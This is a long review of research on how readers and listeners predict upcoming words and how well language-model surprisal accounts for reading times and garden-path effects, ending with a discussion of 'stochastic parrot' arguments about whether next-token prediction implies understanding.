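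| Chance that the expected word appears | Observed benefit | Constant prediction, linear law | Constant prediction, logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26 ms | 28 ms | 26 ms |
| 57% | 18 ms | 16 ms | 24 ms |
| 14% | 4 ms | 4 ms | 17 ms |

Readers who always predicted would produce these results if the linear law were right. But the evidence on reading times now favours the logarithmic law, under which a word with a 14% chance of appearing would still be much easier to read than one that is almost impossible to guess. The observed benefit was 4 milliseconds, with a standard error of about 4, so a benefit of 17 milliseconds is well outside the likely range. This makes it more likely that the third group predicted less, although the calculation assumes the students learned the percentages accurately.

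The result is also a problem for the view that people predict automatically by association. On that view, "web" and "spun" should activate "spider" whatever the other sentences in the experiment are like. When people respond to pairs of single words, related pairs such as "doctor" and "nurse" usually keep some advantage even if they are very rare. In whole sentences, that advantage nearly disappeared.

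In another experiment, Brothers and colleagues asked 24 students to read short passages while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In the first half, the students read for comprehension. In the second, they tried to predict the last word of each passage. The difference in the N400 between words with cloze probabilities of about 51% and 1% grew from 4.2 to 5.8 microvolts. In a control experiment, 18 students read for comprehension throughout, and the difference did not grow. Readers can therefore increase the effect of context by trying to predict, but most of the effect was already present when they were reading for comprehension.

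### Listeners who seem not to predict

If prediction were necessary for understanding, everyone who understands a language should do it. *Spoken Language-Mediated Anticipatory Eye-Movements Are Modulated by Reading Ability* (Mishra, Singh and colleagues, 2012) compared 28 university students in Allahabad, India, with 30 adults who worked in jobs such as cleaning and food service. The students averaged 15 years of schooling and the workers two. The students correctly read aloud about 94 of 96 printed words, and the workers about six.

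Both groups looked at four pictures while they heard simple Hindi sentences, such as one that means "You will now see a tall door". The adjective, "uncha" ("tall" or "high"), pointed to the door because people associate it with doors and because its gender matched only the word for door. The noun began an average of 1,560 milliseconds after the adjective did. By about 1,000 milliseconds after the adjective began, well before the noun, the students were looking at the door significantly more than they had at the start. The workers did so only from about 2,000 milliseconds, when they had heard much or all of the noun.

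The workers understood the sentences and looked at the right picture soon after they heard its name, so they did not need to anticipate the name to understand. The difference between the groups may not come from reading, because they also differed in education and occupation. The early effect in the students was small, with the share of looks at the door rising from 26% to 29%. Mishra and colleagues claim only that people with little schooling did not predict consistently with these sentences.

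Other groups also seem to predict less than young adults listening to their first language. Pickering and Gambi describe an experiment in which people listened to sentences such as "The tourists expected rain when the sun went behind the…", which almost everyone completes with "cloud". Native English speakers looked at a picture of a clown, whose name sounds like "cloud", between 500 and 350 milliseconds before they heard the word. Japanese speakers of English did not look at the clown until they heard "cloud", so they knew the sounds but had not predicted them. Such differences can disappear in highly proficient second-language speakers.

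The evidence about older adults is mixed. In older readers, DeLong and colleagues found an effect for the nouns but not for "a" and "an". The missing article effect means little, because that effect now looks so small in younger readers. In eye-tracking studies, older readers skip words more often than younger readers, which suggests they may guess more, but they also go back to earlier text more often.

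*Case Clozed* (Waite, Yacovone and Snedeker, 2025) reviews an experiment on "a" and "an" with children aged two to five. The children saw pictures of an ice cream cone and a ball and heard "Can you see an…", followed by a pause of more than a second. Adults looked at the ice cream during the pause, but the children did not. But the children could anticipate an object from meaning. When they saw two ice cream cones and one ball and heard "Can you see one…", they looked at the ball before they heard its name.

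### What a missing effect can mean

These results seem to show that people can understand without predicting, but Ryskin and Nieuwland warn that an absent effect is hard to interpret. An experimenter might treat "kite" as the predictable ending of the breezy-day sentence and "airplane" as the unpredictable one, and find that readers respond to both in the same way. The readers may have pre-activated nothing and still understood the sentence. Or they may have strongly expected "drone", so that both words surprised them, or expected twenty flying things, including "kite" and "airplane", with a probability of 5% each. An experiment with too few people could also miss a small advantage for "kite".

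This ambiguity affects the study in Allahabad. Mishra and colleagues chose their adjectives by asking 15 literate Hindi speakers which nouns each one brought to mind. Workers with two years of schooling may associate "uncha" with something other than a door. But the workers could still have used the adjective's gender, which matched only one picture, so different associations cannot fully explain the result.

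Ryskin, Levy and Fedorenko (2020), in *Do domain-general executive resources play a role in linguistic prediction?*, argue that children, older adults and second-language speakers could show weaker prediction effects than young native speakers because they have experienced different amounts and kinds of language. They may predict as much as anyone else but expect different words, or they may predict less because their experience makes predictions less useful to them. Researchers often attribute the weaker effects to limited executive function instead, which people might need to remember the context, keep several possible continuations active or suppress unlikely ones. On either of the explanations based on experience, prediction does not draw on a limited general resource.

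Recordings of brain activity during stories offer some support for the view that prediction is part of ordinary language processing. Ryskin and Nieuwland report that surprisal affects the language areas but not the network people use for many kinds of demanding tasks. However, in the second-task experiment, keeping track of letter colours weakened the effect of predictability. This suggests that prediction needs general attention, unless distracted readers simply understood less of the context.

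Huettig and Mani reply that a theory becomes untestable if its defenders can always say that people made predictions too weak or too unusual to detect. This is a fair objection to the claim that everyone always predicts, but researchers can answer it by measuring what each group expects instead of assuming that it expects what students do. Ryskin and colleagues recommend separate measures of predictability for each population, and Waite and colleagues show that this is possible with young children. They showed 45 five- and six-year-olds a cartoon version of a storybook and paused it before certain words so that the children could guess the next one. The children often guessed the correct word or one related in meaning, and the six-year-olds were more accurate than the five-year-olds.

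Guessing the next word aloud without time pressure shows that children know enough to predict, but not that they predict while they listen. *Understanding words in context* recorded children's brain responses in a natural listening task and attributes the effect of predictability mainly to prediction rather than integration. This interpretation rests partly on measuring predictability by how often adults could guess the next word, but such scores also partly reflect how well a word fits the context.

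### Preparing for what is new

Fernanda Ferreira and Suphasiree Chantavarin argued in 2018 that the debate had neglected what language is for. People usually speak to tell listeners something they do not know. They tend to put familiar information early in a sentence, so that the listener can identify the topic, and new information later. If so, words should not become steadily easier to predict as a sentence goes on, and the highly predictable last words that experimenters favour are unusual.

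Their example is a question about what someone ate for lunch. The answer might begin "I had a…", and the rest must be at least somewhat uncertain, or there would be no reason to ask. But the listener can still prepare for a kind of food. If 32 foods were equally likely, the next word would carry 5 bits of surprisal, compared with 15 bits if 32,768 nouns were equally likely. Preparation would remove two thirds of the uncertainty, and the listener would still learn something from the answer.

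Ferreira and Chantavarin call this state preparedness and compare it to that of a tennis player waiting for a serve. In their account, preparedness comes from integration. Listeners first fit what they have heard into a detailed understanding of the conversation, and this understanding prepares them for some kinds of information more than others. It rarely leads them to expect one specific word. A listener who did not understand the question about lunch would have no reason to expect food.

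The argument explains why people could benefit from prediction even though they seldom guess the exact word. It does not rule out pre-activation, because Ferreira and Chantavarin accept that preparedness may involve activating features of meaning in advance, as Federmeier and Kutas proposed for "palms" and "pines". They disagree mainly with theories in which people predict first and understand by correcting their predictions.

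## Where language models' predictions differ from readers'

Someone who has asked a friend about lunch may be ready to hear about food without expecting any particular dish, whereas a language model gives every possible next token its own probability. Psycholinguists still use these probabilities to estimate what readers expect. Using this method, Shain and colleagues found that reading time rises roughly in proportion to surprisal. For some years, more accurate models seemed to give better estimates. Since about 2022, however, researchers have found that the most accurate models often predict reading times less well than weaker ones, and that standard models greatly underestimate the trouble people have with garden-path sentences.

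### How researchers measure the fit

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, followed what has become the usual procedure. They began with a baseline regression, which estimates how long people spend on each word without using the context. It included the word's length and position in the sentence. For eye-tracking data, it also included how far the eyes had just moved and whether the reader had looked at the previous word. They then fitted a second regression that added the word's surprisal according to one language model:

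baseline: log(reading time) = b₀ + b₁ × length + b₂ × position + …

with surprisal: log(reading time) = b₀ + b₁ × length + b₂ × position + … + c × surprisal

The regressions are compared by log-likelihood, which is higher when the estimates lie closer to the observed reading times. If the errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, each measurement contributes this much to the gain:

gain = (error without surprisal² − error with surprisal²) / 2σ²

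Suppose that σ is 100 milliseconds and adding surprisal cuts the error on one word from 50 milliseconds to 40. The gain is (2,500 − 1,600) / 20,000, or 0.045. Gains on single words are tiny and sometimes negative, but they add up over hundreds of thousands of measurements. Researchers repeat this with surprisal from other language models and treat the model with the largest total gain as the best predictor of reading times. The total depends on the number of measurements, so they can only use it to compare models on the same data.

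Researchers also need to know how well each model predicts text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the model's average surprisal in bits per token. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with an average surprisal of 6 bits has a perplexity of 64, as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

### Better models, worse fits

In 2018, Goodkind and Bicknell compared models that count word sequences with early neural networks. They found that surprisal improved predictions of reading times more when it came from a model with lower perplexity, and that this relationship was linear. Studies from 2020 and 2021 found much the same. This makes sense if readers have learned the statistics of their language well, because a better model of the text is then also a better model of the reader.

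The pattern reversed with larger transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Oh and Schuler tested 17 of them from three families, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT. Models within a family have similar designs and training data but differ in size. The largest OPT model tested had 66 billion weights, over 500 times as many as the smallest. Oh and Schuler used self-paced reading times from Natural Stories, in which 181 people read ten stories, and eye-tracking data from the ten newspaper readers Smith and Levy had studied. In all three families and both data sets, the smallest model gave the largest gain, and the gain shrank as the models grew and their perplexity fell.

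Oh and Schuler then checked which words caused the errors. Regressions using surprisal from larger models underestimated reading times for nouns and adjectives, and especially for names, and partly compensated by overestimating them for function words such as conjunctions. Larger models therefore gave high probabilities to informative words that readers did not expect.

*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Most models of the sizes common at the time predicted reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and less well with further training. Newly trained smaller models also reached a point after which their predictions of reading times got worse as their perplexity fell. The earlier and later studies can therefore both be right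 if the earlier ones used models that had not reached that point.

### Knowing and remembering too much

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) argue that large models now predict the next word much better than people can. They attribute this to the models' long-term memory of their training text and short-term memory of the text at hand.

Models and readers can differ in what they retain in long-term memory, as in the fragment "Elvis Presley was born in the city of…". A model that has processed the fact often enough will give "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers never knew it or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas models such as Llama 3 have been trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models can also memorise some passages after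 only a few exposures.

Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 90%, which is a surprisal of about 0.15 bits. For a reader who expects some American city and finds a hundred of them equally likely, the surprisal is 6.6 bits. If each bit adds 3 milliseconds to reading time, the reading time predicted from the model's surprisal would be about 20 milliseconds too short. Such a reader would still find any plausible city easier than an unrelated word, as Federmeier and Kutas found for "pines" in place of "palms". Oh and Linzen suspect that models spread their probability over related words less than people do, because training rewards only the word that occurred.

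Readers' limited short-term memory makes their predictions differ from models' when a text repeats something. Oh and Linzen give the example of a text that mentions onions, continues for thousands of words, and then mentions them again. A transformer calculates the next token's probability from a weighted combination of its stored representations of earlier tokens. These representations do not fade with time, so the early "onions" can still raise the probability of the later one, even though most readers will have forgotten the first mention. When people read a passage a second time, they speed up less than they would if they remembered it word for word, while models give the repeated words probabilities close to one.

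Oh and Linzen acknowledge that the evidence for their explanation is preliminary and mostly correlational, because most of the reading times come from ordinary texts that did not systematically vary what readers knew or had to remember. In 2025, Oh and other colleagues found that the reversal remained in models whose training text did not contain the test passages. This counts against a simpler explanation, that the models had been trained on those passages, as Shain and colleagues suspected of GPT-3. A study of specialist readers also supports the role of knowledge. Training a model on some biology or physics text made it better at predicting how people with that expertise read, but too much of this training made it worse.

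### Making models forget

If perfect recall makes models' predictions less like readers', making the models forget should reduce the difference. Thamma and Heilbron (2025) tested this in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, using small transformers with about 14 million weights. They trained the models on 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, and later on 100 million. Much of the text was transcribed speech or material for children.

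Half of the models simulated forgetting by multiplying the weight on each earlier token by a number that shrank with its distance. The most recent ten tokens, or about seven words, kept their full weight because people remember the last few words almost exactly. Each of these models was paired with one that had no simulated forgetting but had the same starting weights and was trained on the same text in the same order, so only the forgetting differed.

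The forgetful models learned slightly more. Their average surprisal on new text was lower by about 0.02 bits per token after training on 10 million words and 0.03 bits after 100 million. They also did better on a grammar test, in which a model should give the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. Their scores were higher by about one percentage point with the smaller training set and two with the larger. Most grammatical links are between nearby words, so a bias towards recent words probably helps a model that has little text to learn from.

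But forgetting made the models worse at predicting reading times, in both Natural Stories and the Dundee eye-tracking data. Too much training text cannot explain this, since the models had processed no more words than a child. Excessive memorisation does not seem to explain it either. The errors were largest for rare words, as in large models, but Thamma and Heilbron did not find the underestimated reading times that memorisation would produce.

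This shows that human-like forgetting need not produce human-like expectations, but it doesn't refute Oh and Linzen's account of large models. With so little training, the usual relationship still held, and models trained on 100 million words fitted readers better than those trained on 10 million. Other studies have found that a bias towards recent words improves the fit, but in one of them, de Varda and Marelli chose the strength of the bias to match reading times. Thamma and Heilbron set the strength independently, which makes their study a fairer test of the idea. The test is still crude, because they let words fade with distance alone, whereas people remember some words long after they have forgotten others.

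### Counting short sequences

Apart from any difference in knowledge, readers may differ from large models because their eyes move on before the full context has had time to affect them. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times in ordinary text mostly reflect how often a word follows the one or two words before it.

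Their argument begins with timing. Readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs more than 100 of these to prepare the eye movement, so it must begin preparing to leave a word no more than about 450 milliseconds after the eyes reached the previous one. The N400 to that previous word lasts from roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds, so by then the reader may not have integrated the word and may know little more than which word it was. Predicting the next word from counts of two-word sequences requires only that information.

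Michaelov and Levy calculated surprisal from counts in six collections of text, some with trillions of tokens, and compared it with eye movements in the Provo Corpus. Surprisal based on word frequency and two-word sequences correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened as the sequences grew to three, four and five words. More text did not make the simplest counts less useful for predicting reading times, though it does make transformers less useful.

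They then followed three families of transformers through training. Early in training, a model's probabilities resemble word frequencies, then counts of two-word sequences, then counts of longer ones. Later, they diverge from all of these. The models' surprisal correlated best with reading times at about the point where it most resembled counts of two- or three-word sequences. In Pythia, a family of models whose developers released versions from many points in training, this happened at about two billion tokens, where Oh and Schuler had found the best fit.

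This doesn't show that readers count short sequences, because many properties of a model change together during training. Such counts also can't explain every effect of context. In Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences about glasses, the words just before the target were the same in all three versions, yet people read the target faster when an earlier phrase made it predictable. Michaelov and Levy accept that longer contexts matter and limit their claim to ordinary prose, where such effects may be too small to notice. They also mention evidence that as language models improve, they keep getting better at predicting the N400. That fits the timing argument, since the N400 peaks after the eyes have usually left the word. But Lin and Schuler found the same reversal in brain scans as in reading times, and the speed of eye movements doesn't obviously explain that.

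### Three collections of Chinese text

Almost all of this evidence comes from English. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese web text and saved 40 versions of each during training. They compared the models' surprisal with the eye movements of three groups of readers, who had read a translated detective novel, news reports or encyclopedia-style passages. Surprisal improved the estimates of eye movements in every case. Earlier studies had found little or no effect of surprisal in Chinese, perhaps because they had less data or used models not trained mainly on Chinese.

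The table shows the average gain in log-likelihood for the total time spent on a word, late in training.

| Weights in the model | Novel | News | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,216 | 365 | 100 |
| 70 million | 2,219 | 488 | 103 |
| 160 million | 2,506 | 508 | 100 |
| 410 million | 2,610 | 396 | 68 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,642 | 396 | 28 |

For the novel, larger models were better, as in the pre-2021 studies. For the encyclopedia passages, the largest model gave little more than a quarter of the gain of the smallest. For news, a medium-sized model was best.

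Resemblance to counts of short word sequences explains only part of this. The largest model's correlation with counts of three-word sequences fell by 0.19 between its peak and the end of training for both the novel and the news reports. Its gain in predicting total reading time fell by 24% from its peak for the news, but by only 3% for the novel.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the type of text may matter, but the novel was the only story of the three, so they cannot separate the effect of genre from that of its other properties. Genre alone is an unlikely explanation, because Michaelov and Levy also used eye movements from people reading a detective novel, in English, and found that the models whose predictions most resembled counts of short word sequences fit best. The reversal is therefore common but not universal, and no single explanation yet accounts for all the cases.

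### Garden-path sentences

The disagreements over model size concern fairly small differences in fit. Garden-path sentences produce a much larger gap. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give this pair:

- The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef.
- The girl who was fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef.

Readers of the first sentence usually assume that the girl is feeding a lamb. The word "was" doesn't fit that interpretation, so they have to work out that someone served her lamb. In the second sentence, "who was" prevents the mistake. The garden-path effect is the difference in reading time between the two sentences from "was" onwards.

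On Levy's theory, surprisal should account for the slowdown at "was", because the word is improbable for a reader who favours the wrong interpretation. Van Schijndel and Linzen devised a test of this in 2021. Researchers first use ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then multiply that figure by the extra surprisal in the garden-path sentence. If surprisal is all that matters, the result should match the slowdown measured in readers.

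In 2024, Huang and colleagues ran the largest such test, measuring the self-paced reading times of 2,000 people. In sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb, readers spent over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the two words after it than they did in the unambiguous version. GPT-2's surprisal over those words was about 4 bits higher, and in ordinary sentences each bit added about 2 milliseconds of reading time. The predicted slowdown was therefore about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

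The mismatch is too large for a slightly better model to remove. At 2 milliseconds per bit of surprisal, a 300-millisecond delay would require 150 extra bits, or 50 for each of the three words. Readers would have to find each word about a million billion (2⁵⁰) times less likely than in the unambiguous sentence.

One possible remedy is to separate two reasons why a word can be improbable. "Was" might be an unlikely word, or it might reveal an unlikely grammatical structure, and the second kind of surprise might slow readers more. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, calculated a separate surprisal for the structure. As it should be, this surprisal was higher at the word that resolved the ambiguity and not before it. But it still predicted much less slowing than they observed.

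### Keeping fewer interpretations open

People may have trouble because they can keep only one or two interpretations in mind, while a language model can in effect keep many. Timkey and colleagues tested this explanation. The probability of the next word is an average over interpretations:

P(word | context) = Σ P(interpretation | context) × P(word | interpretation, context)

As an invented example, suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb", the correct interpretation, in which the girl is being fed, has a probability of 5%. Suppose also that "was" has a probability of 10% under that interpretation and one in 100,000 if the girl is doing the feeding. The overall probability of "was" is then about 0.5%, or 7.6 bits of surprisal, compared with 3.3 bits in the unambiguous sentence. The difference of 4.3 bits is close to GPT-2's. For a reader who had discarded the correct interpretation, "was"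 would have a probability of one in 100,000, or 16.6 bits. The difference would rise to 13.3 bits, but at 2 milliseconds per bit, that would still add only 27 milliseconds of reading time.

Timkey and colleagues found much the same with real models. They used a type of neural network that predicts a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words, which let them set the maximum number of structures it kept, from 1 to 1,000. The predicted garden-path effects were larger with two to ten structures than with hundreds, as the hypothesis implies. They were smallest with only one, because that structure was usually a poor one even for the unambiguous sentences. But every version predicted much smaller effects than readers show, even when the researchers allowed only structures in which the girl was doing the feeding. Models therefore underestimate the effects both because they keep the right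 interpretation available and because they give too much probability to a word that is ungrammatical on the wrong one.

A limit on the number of structures would also have to suit ordinary sentences, but on those the models fitted readers better with more structures, up to about 25. Timkey and colleagues conclude that theories need a further process, such as reanalysis, in which readers notice that their interpretation has failed and build another. A 2025 eye-tracking study by Timkey and others supports this. Surprisal accounted for the garden-path effect when readers did not go back to earlier words, but it greatly underestimated how often readers went back from the disambiguating word.

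### A model that does reproduce the effect

These tests show that models trained to predict text do not match readers, but some other set of probabilities might. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) tried to build a model that does. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on garden-path sentences so that reading times calculated from its surprisal came closer to those Huang and colleagues had recorded. They also penalised changes in the number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal. Without the penalty, training could lower the surprisal of ordinary words and raise the number of milliseconds per bit, which would increase the predicted delay without making the critical words less probable.

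They tested the result on sentences with different verbs and critical words. The table shows how much of readers' delay on the word after "remained" the smallest GPT-2 model reproduced.

| Sentence | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm… | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm… | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm… | 15% | 73% |

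Training on only one of the three types also improved the estimates for the other two, so the model had not just learned a particular sentence pattern. Its surprisal also matched readers better on three collections of ordinary text, although its perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80, meaning it predicted the text less well.

The method worked less well for some relative clauses. People spend longer on "attacked" in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". Many psycholinguists attribute this to the effort of remembering the reporter for longer, whereas standard surprisal predicts the opposite pattern. After training on such pairs, the best model captured only 22% of the difference, and the fit to ordinary text usually got worse.

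This experiment shows that the failure of existing models does not rule out surprisal as an explanation of garden-path effects. It is weak evidence for that explanation, though, because the probabilities came partly from the reading times they were meant to explain. Yoshida and colleagues ask what result could count against surprisal theory if researchers can train a model this way.

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that no result could. Take any measure of difficulty, and give each possible next word a probability that shrinks with its difficulty:

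P(word | context) = 2^(−difficulty) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible words, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose only three words can come next, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. The numerators are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so Z is 0.875 and the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%. Their surprisals are 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits, each 0.19 lower than the difficulty. Surprisal theory allows for a constant of this kind, so it would hold perfectly whatever the difficulties were.

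Cotterell compares this with "survival of the fittest", which is empty if "fittest" only means "those that survive". Biologists avoided the circularity by tying fitness to an organism's physical traits. For two decades, psycholinguists avoided it by estimating probabilities from large collections of text, independently of reading times. That made surprisal theory testable, because a better model of the text should have predicted reading times better. Cotterell thinks the reversal with model size has undermined this solution, although a collection closer to what people hear might restore it. Otherwise, researchers need to derive the model from something they know independently about readers, such as the limits of memory. Thamma and Heilbron's forgetful models, an attempt of this kind, fitted reading times worse.

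### Similar surprisal from different computations

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that researchers treat language models as interchangeable sources of probabilities and then pick whichever fits best. They compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, three transformers of similar size. RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas the other two use only the preceding text. Researchers can convert the output of any layer in a transformer into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last.

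Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared language models' predictions with people's completions of over 3,000 sentence fragments in a cloze task. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92 with each other, and both correlated moderately with people's answers. But in Pythia, the probabilities of the words people had chosen rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa they changed sharply at the end. For another set of fragments, the researchers checked how many of each layer's ten most probable tokens were real words. Pythia's early layers produced mostly fragments of code and punctuation. RoBERTa produced words at first, then mostly pieces of words and symbols in its middle layers, then words again. GPT-2 produced mostly words until just before the last layer, where the number of words dropped.

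Some researchers conclude that a good correlation between surprisal and reading times says little about how people understand sentences. John Hale's original version of surprisal theory included a grammar and a procedure for applying it, but researchers who take probabilities from GPT-2 have no comparable account of where those probabilities come from. Cotterell replies that this objection would apply to any test of a theory about what the mind computes, since every such test depends on a particular way of computing it. Surprisal theory makes a claim only about probabilities, so two models that produce the same probabilities test it equally well. The objection is stronger against inferring from the correlation that readers form expectations the way GPT-2 does.

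There is some evidence that reading times are also related to how a model reaches its prediction. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) measured how far through a model's layers each word's surprisal settled, using ten models and eight collections of English reading times. People read words whose surprisal settled late more slowly than equally surprising words whose surprisal settled early. Adding this measure improved the fit to reading times by about a third as much as adding entropy, and the improvement varied so much between collections that the average was not reliably above zero. If the effect holds up, a model's layers contain information relevant to reading that its final probability for a word does not.

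Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also point to an error in Natural Stories, which more than 120 papers have cited. The original release matched the self-paced reading times to the wrong words, off by one position. Surprisal still fitted them well, so the researchers ask what such a fit can show. Smith and Levy found that a difficult word often slows reading of the next word too, which may partly explain why surprisal fitted the misaligned times. The reversal with model size does not depend on these data, because Oh and Schuler also found it in the Dundee eye movements.

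## What the human evidence implies about next-token prediction in AI

GPT-2 and Pythia reach nearly the same probabilities through different internal steps, so a reader and a language model could also predict the same word through different processes. This matters for two popular arguments about whether language models understand text. Some people argue that models understand nothing because they only predict the next token, while others argue that models understand as people do because people also predict the next word.

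### The two arguments

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Timnit Gebru were among the researchers who introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models in a 2021 paper. *One Stochastic Parrot Is Harmless* quotes its central claim, that models stitch words together according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". Tyler Austin Harper argued along similar lines in *The Atlantic* in June 2025. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 reply by the journalist Kelsey Piper, quotes Harper's view that models write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another" and do not understand anything at all. Call this argument A:

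1. A language model only estimates which token is likely to come next.
2. A system that does only this uses patterns among words, not their meanings.
3. Understanding a text requires using the meanings of its words.
4. Therefore, language models do not understand text.

Argument B runs in the opposite direction:

1. People understand language by predicting what comes next.
2. Language models also predict what comes next.
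3. Systems that perform the same task do so in the same way.
4. Therefore, language models understand language as people do.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended something close to the first two premises of B in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). On this view, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself, which is a close but not exact analogue of next-token prediction. Alexander allows that brains and models may use different algorithms, and his conclusion is weaker than B's. He concludes only that next-token prediction is no reason to say that people really think and models do not.

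### Objective, computation and goal

Both arguments use "predict" for several things. One is the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. For a language model, this is at first the surprisal of the next token. The objective explains how the model got its weights. Alexander compares it to natural selection, which shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, although someone solving a maths problem is thinking about neither.

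A computation is what a system calculates while it processes a particular text. Alexander's example comes from a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude, the company's language model, predicts where a line of text will break. This is next-token prediction, because a line break is a token. Claude represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the expected length of the line by rotating such curves. This process does not resemble looking up how often a line break follows the previous token.

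According to Oh and Linzen, a person's goal in reading or listening is to build a mental representation of the meaning. Expecting the word "kite" can help by saving time, but someone who expected "drone" and then read "kite" still understands the sentence.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Possibly prediction error, at least in part | Surprisal of the next token at first, then responses that developers prefer |
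| Computation | Activating the meaning and sometimes the form of likely words, perhaps not at every word | Calculating a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step |
| Goal | Working out what the speaker or writer means | Disputed |

A system's objective need not match its computation. Ryskin and Nieuwland note that some models reproduce aspects of people's predictive behaviour even though their objective is to recognise words or to keep their own activity steady. Conversely, a network trained to predict can learn to compute much more than a list of probabilities. In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) draw on a related distinction by the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. They argue that probabilities from a machine are not enough to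 explain human prediction.

These distinctions resolve much of the dispute over A's first premise. Piper points out that next-token prediction is only the first stage of training. When Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into a version of GPT-2 that had been through only this stage, it continued the phrase with invented political history instead of answering. Developers then train models to follow instructions and give accurate, satisfying responses. One reader objected that the later stages only shift the probabilities, so the model is still a next-token predictor.

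Both views are partly right. At every stage of training, the network outputs a set of probabilities for the next token. After the later stages, however, these probabilities no longer estimate how a text from the internet would continue. A high probability for "Hayes" now reflects the kind of answer that training favoured. Producing one token at a time is also weak evidence about how the network arrived at each token, since people speak one word at a time too.

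### What good predictions draw on

The human evidence bears most directly on A's second premise, because people's best predictions depend on what they have understood. Ryskin and Nieuwland describe listeners who look at a picture of a dog when they hear a speaker say "his cat, uh I mean his…". To predict "dog", they have to realise that "cat" was a mistake and work out what the speaker probably meant. Listeners also adjust their expectations to the speaker's interests and fluency, and to whether the speaker tends to finish sentences in surprising ways.

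Predicting the next word therefore doesn't rule out understanding, and Harper's contrast between thinking and guessing the next word does not hold for people. But people are not a counterexample to the premise, which is about systems that do nothing except predict, because people have also seen kites, flown them and asked for them. A defender of A can say that people understand by other means and predict as a result, as Ferreira and Chantavarin suggest with the listener who expects to hear about food. The evidence leaves open whether a system could predict well using only patterns among words.

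Predicting the next word from a short context clearly doesn't require understanding. Counts of two-word sequences involve none, yet they fit reading times in ordinary prose well. Counting soon becomes useless as the context grows. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, over eight times the number of words in the largest training sets that Oh and Linzen mention, and 50,000 times as many four-word sequences. Most of these are nonsense, but most sensible sentences longer than a few words are also new. A model that predicts accurately after a sentence it has never processed must generalise from others.

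To give "dog" a high probability after the speaker's correction, a model needs something that functions like an interpretation. It has to treat "cat" as an error and favour words for similar things. It is still disputed whether this amounts to using meaning. Someone who thinks meaning requires contact with the things words refer to will say it does not, however accurate the predictions. Experiments on people cannot settle this, because every participant has had that contact.

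*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven versions of the parrot argument, and the human evidence is relevant to only some of them. The paper holds that one version, that models are Markov chains that choose each token by fixed probabilities given the last few tokens, was never a serious possibility. It regards another, that models have no social role and cannot be held to account, as impossible to refute, and evidence about how readers predict words would not change that.

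### Same task, different process

Argument B depends on people understanding sentences *by* predicting, which is more than the evidence supports. In an experiment by Brothers, Swaab and Traxler, students whose expectations were usually wrong gained almost nothing from predictable contexts but still understood the sentences. IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI* describes a recent study in *Nature Neuroscience* in which the brain appeared to predict less at the boundaries between sentences and major phrases. A standard language model calculates a full set of probabilities at every position, including those boundaries.

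People also often predict features instead of exact words, as with the trees along the hotel driveway. A language model's output assigns separate probabilities to the tokens "palms" and "pines." A defender of B can plausibly reply that the model may represent "a kind of tree" in its middle layers and choose among words only at the end, but then the evidence for B has to come from inside the model, because the predictions do not show it.

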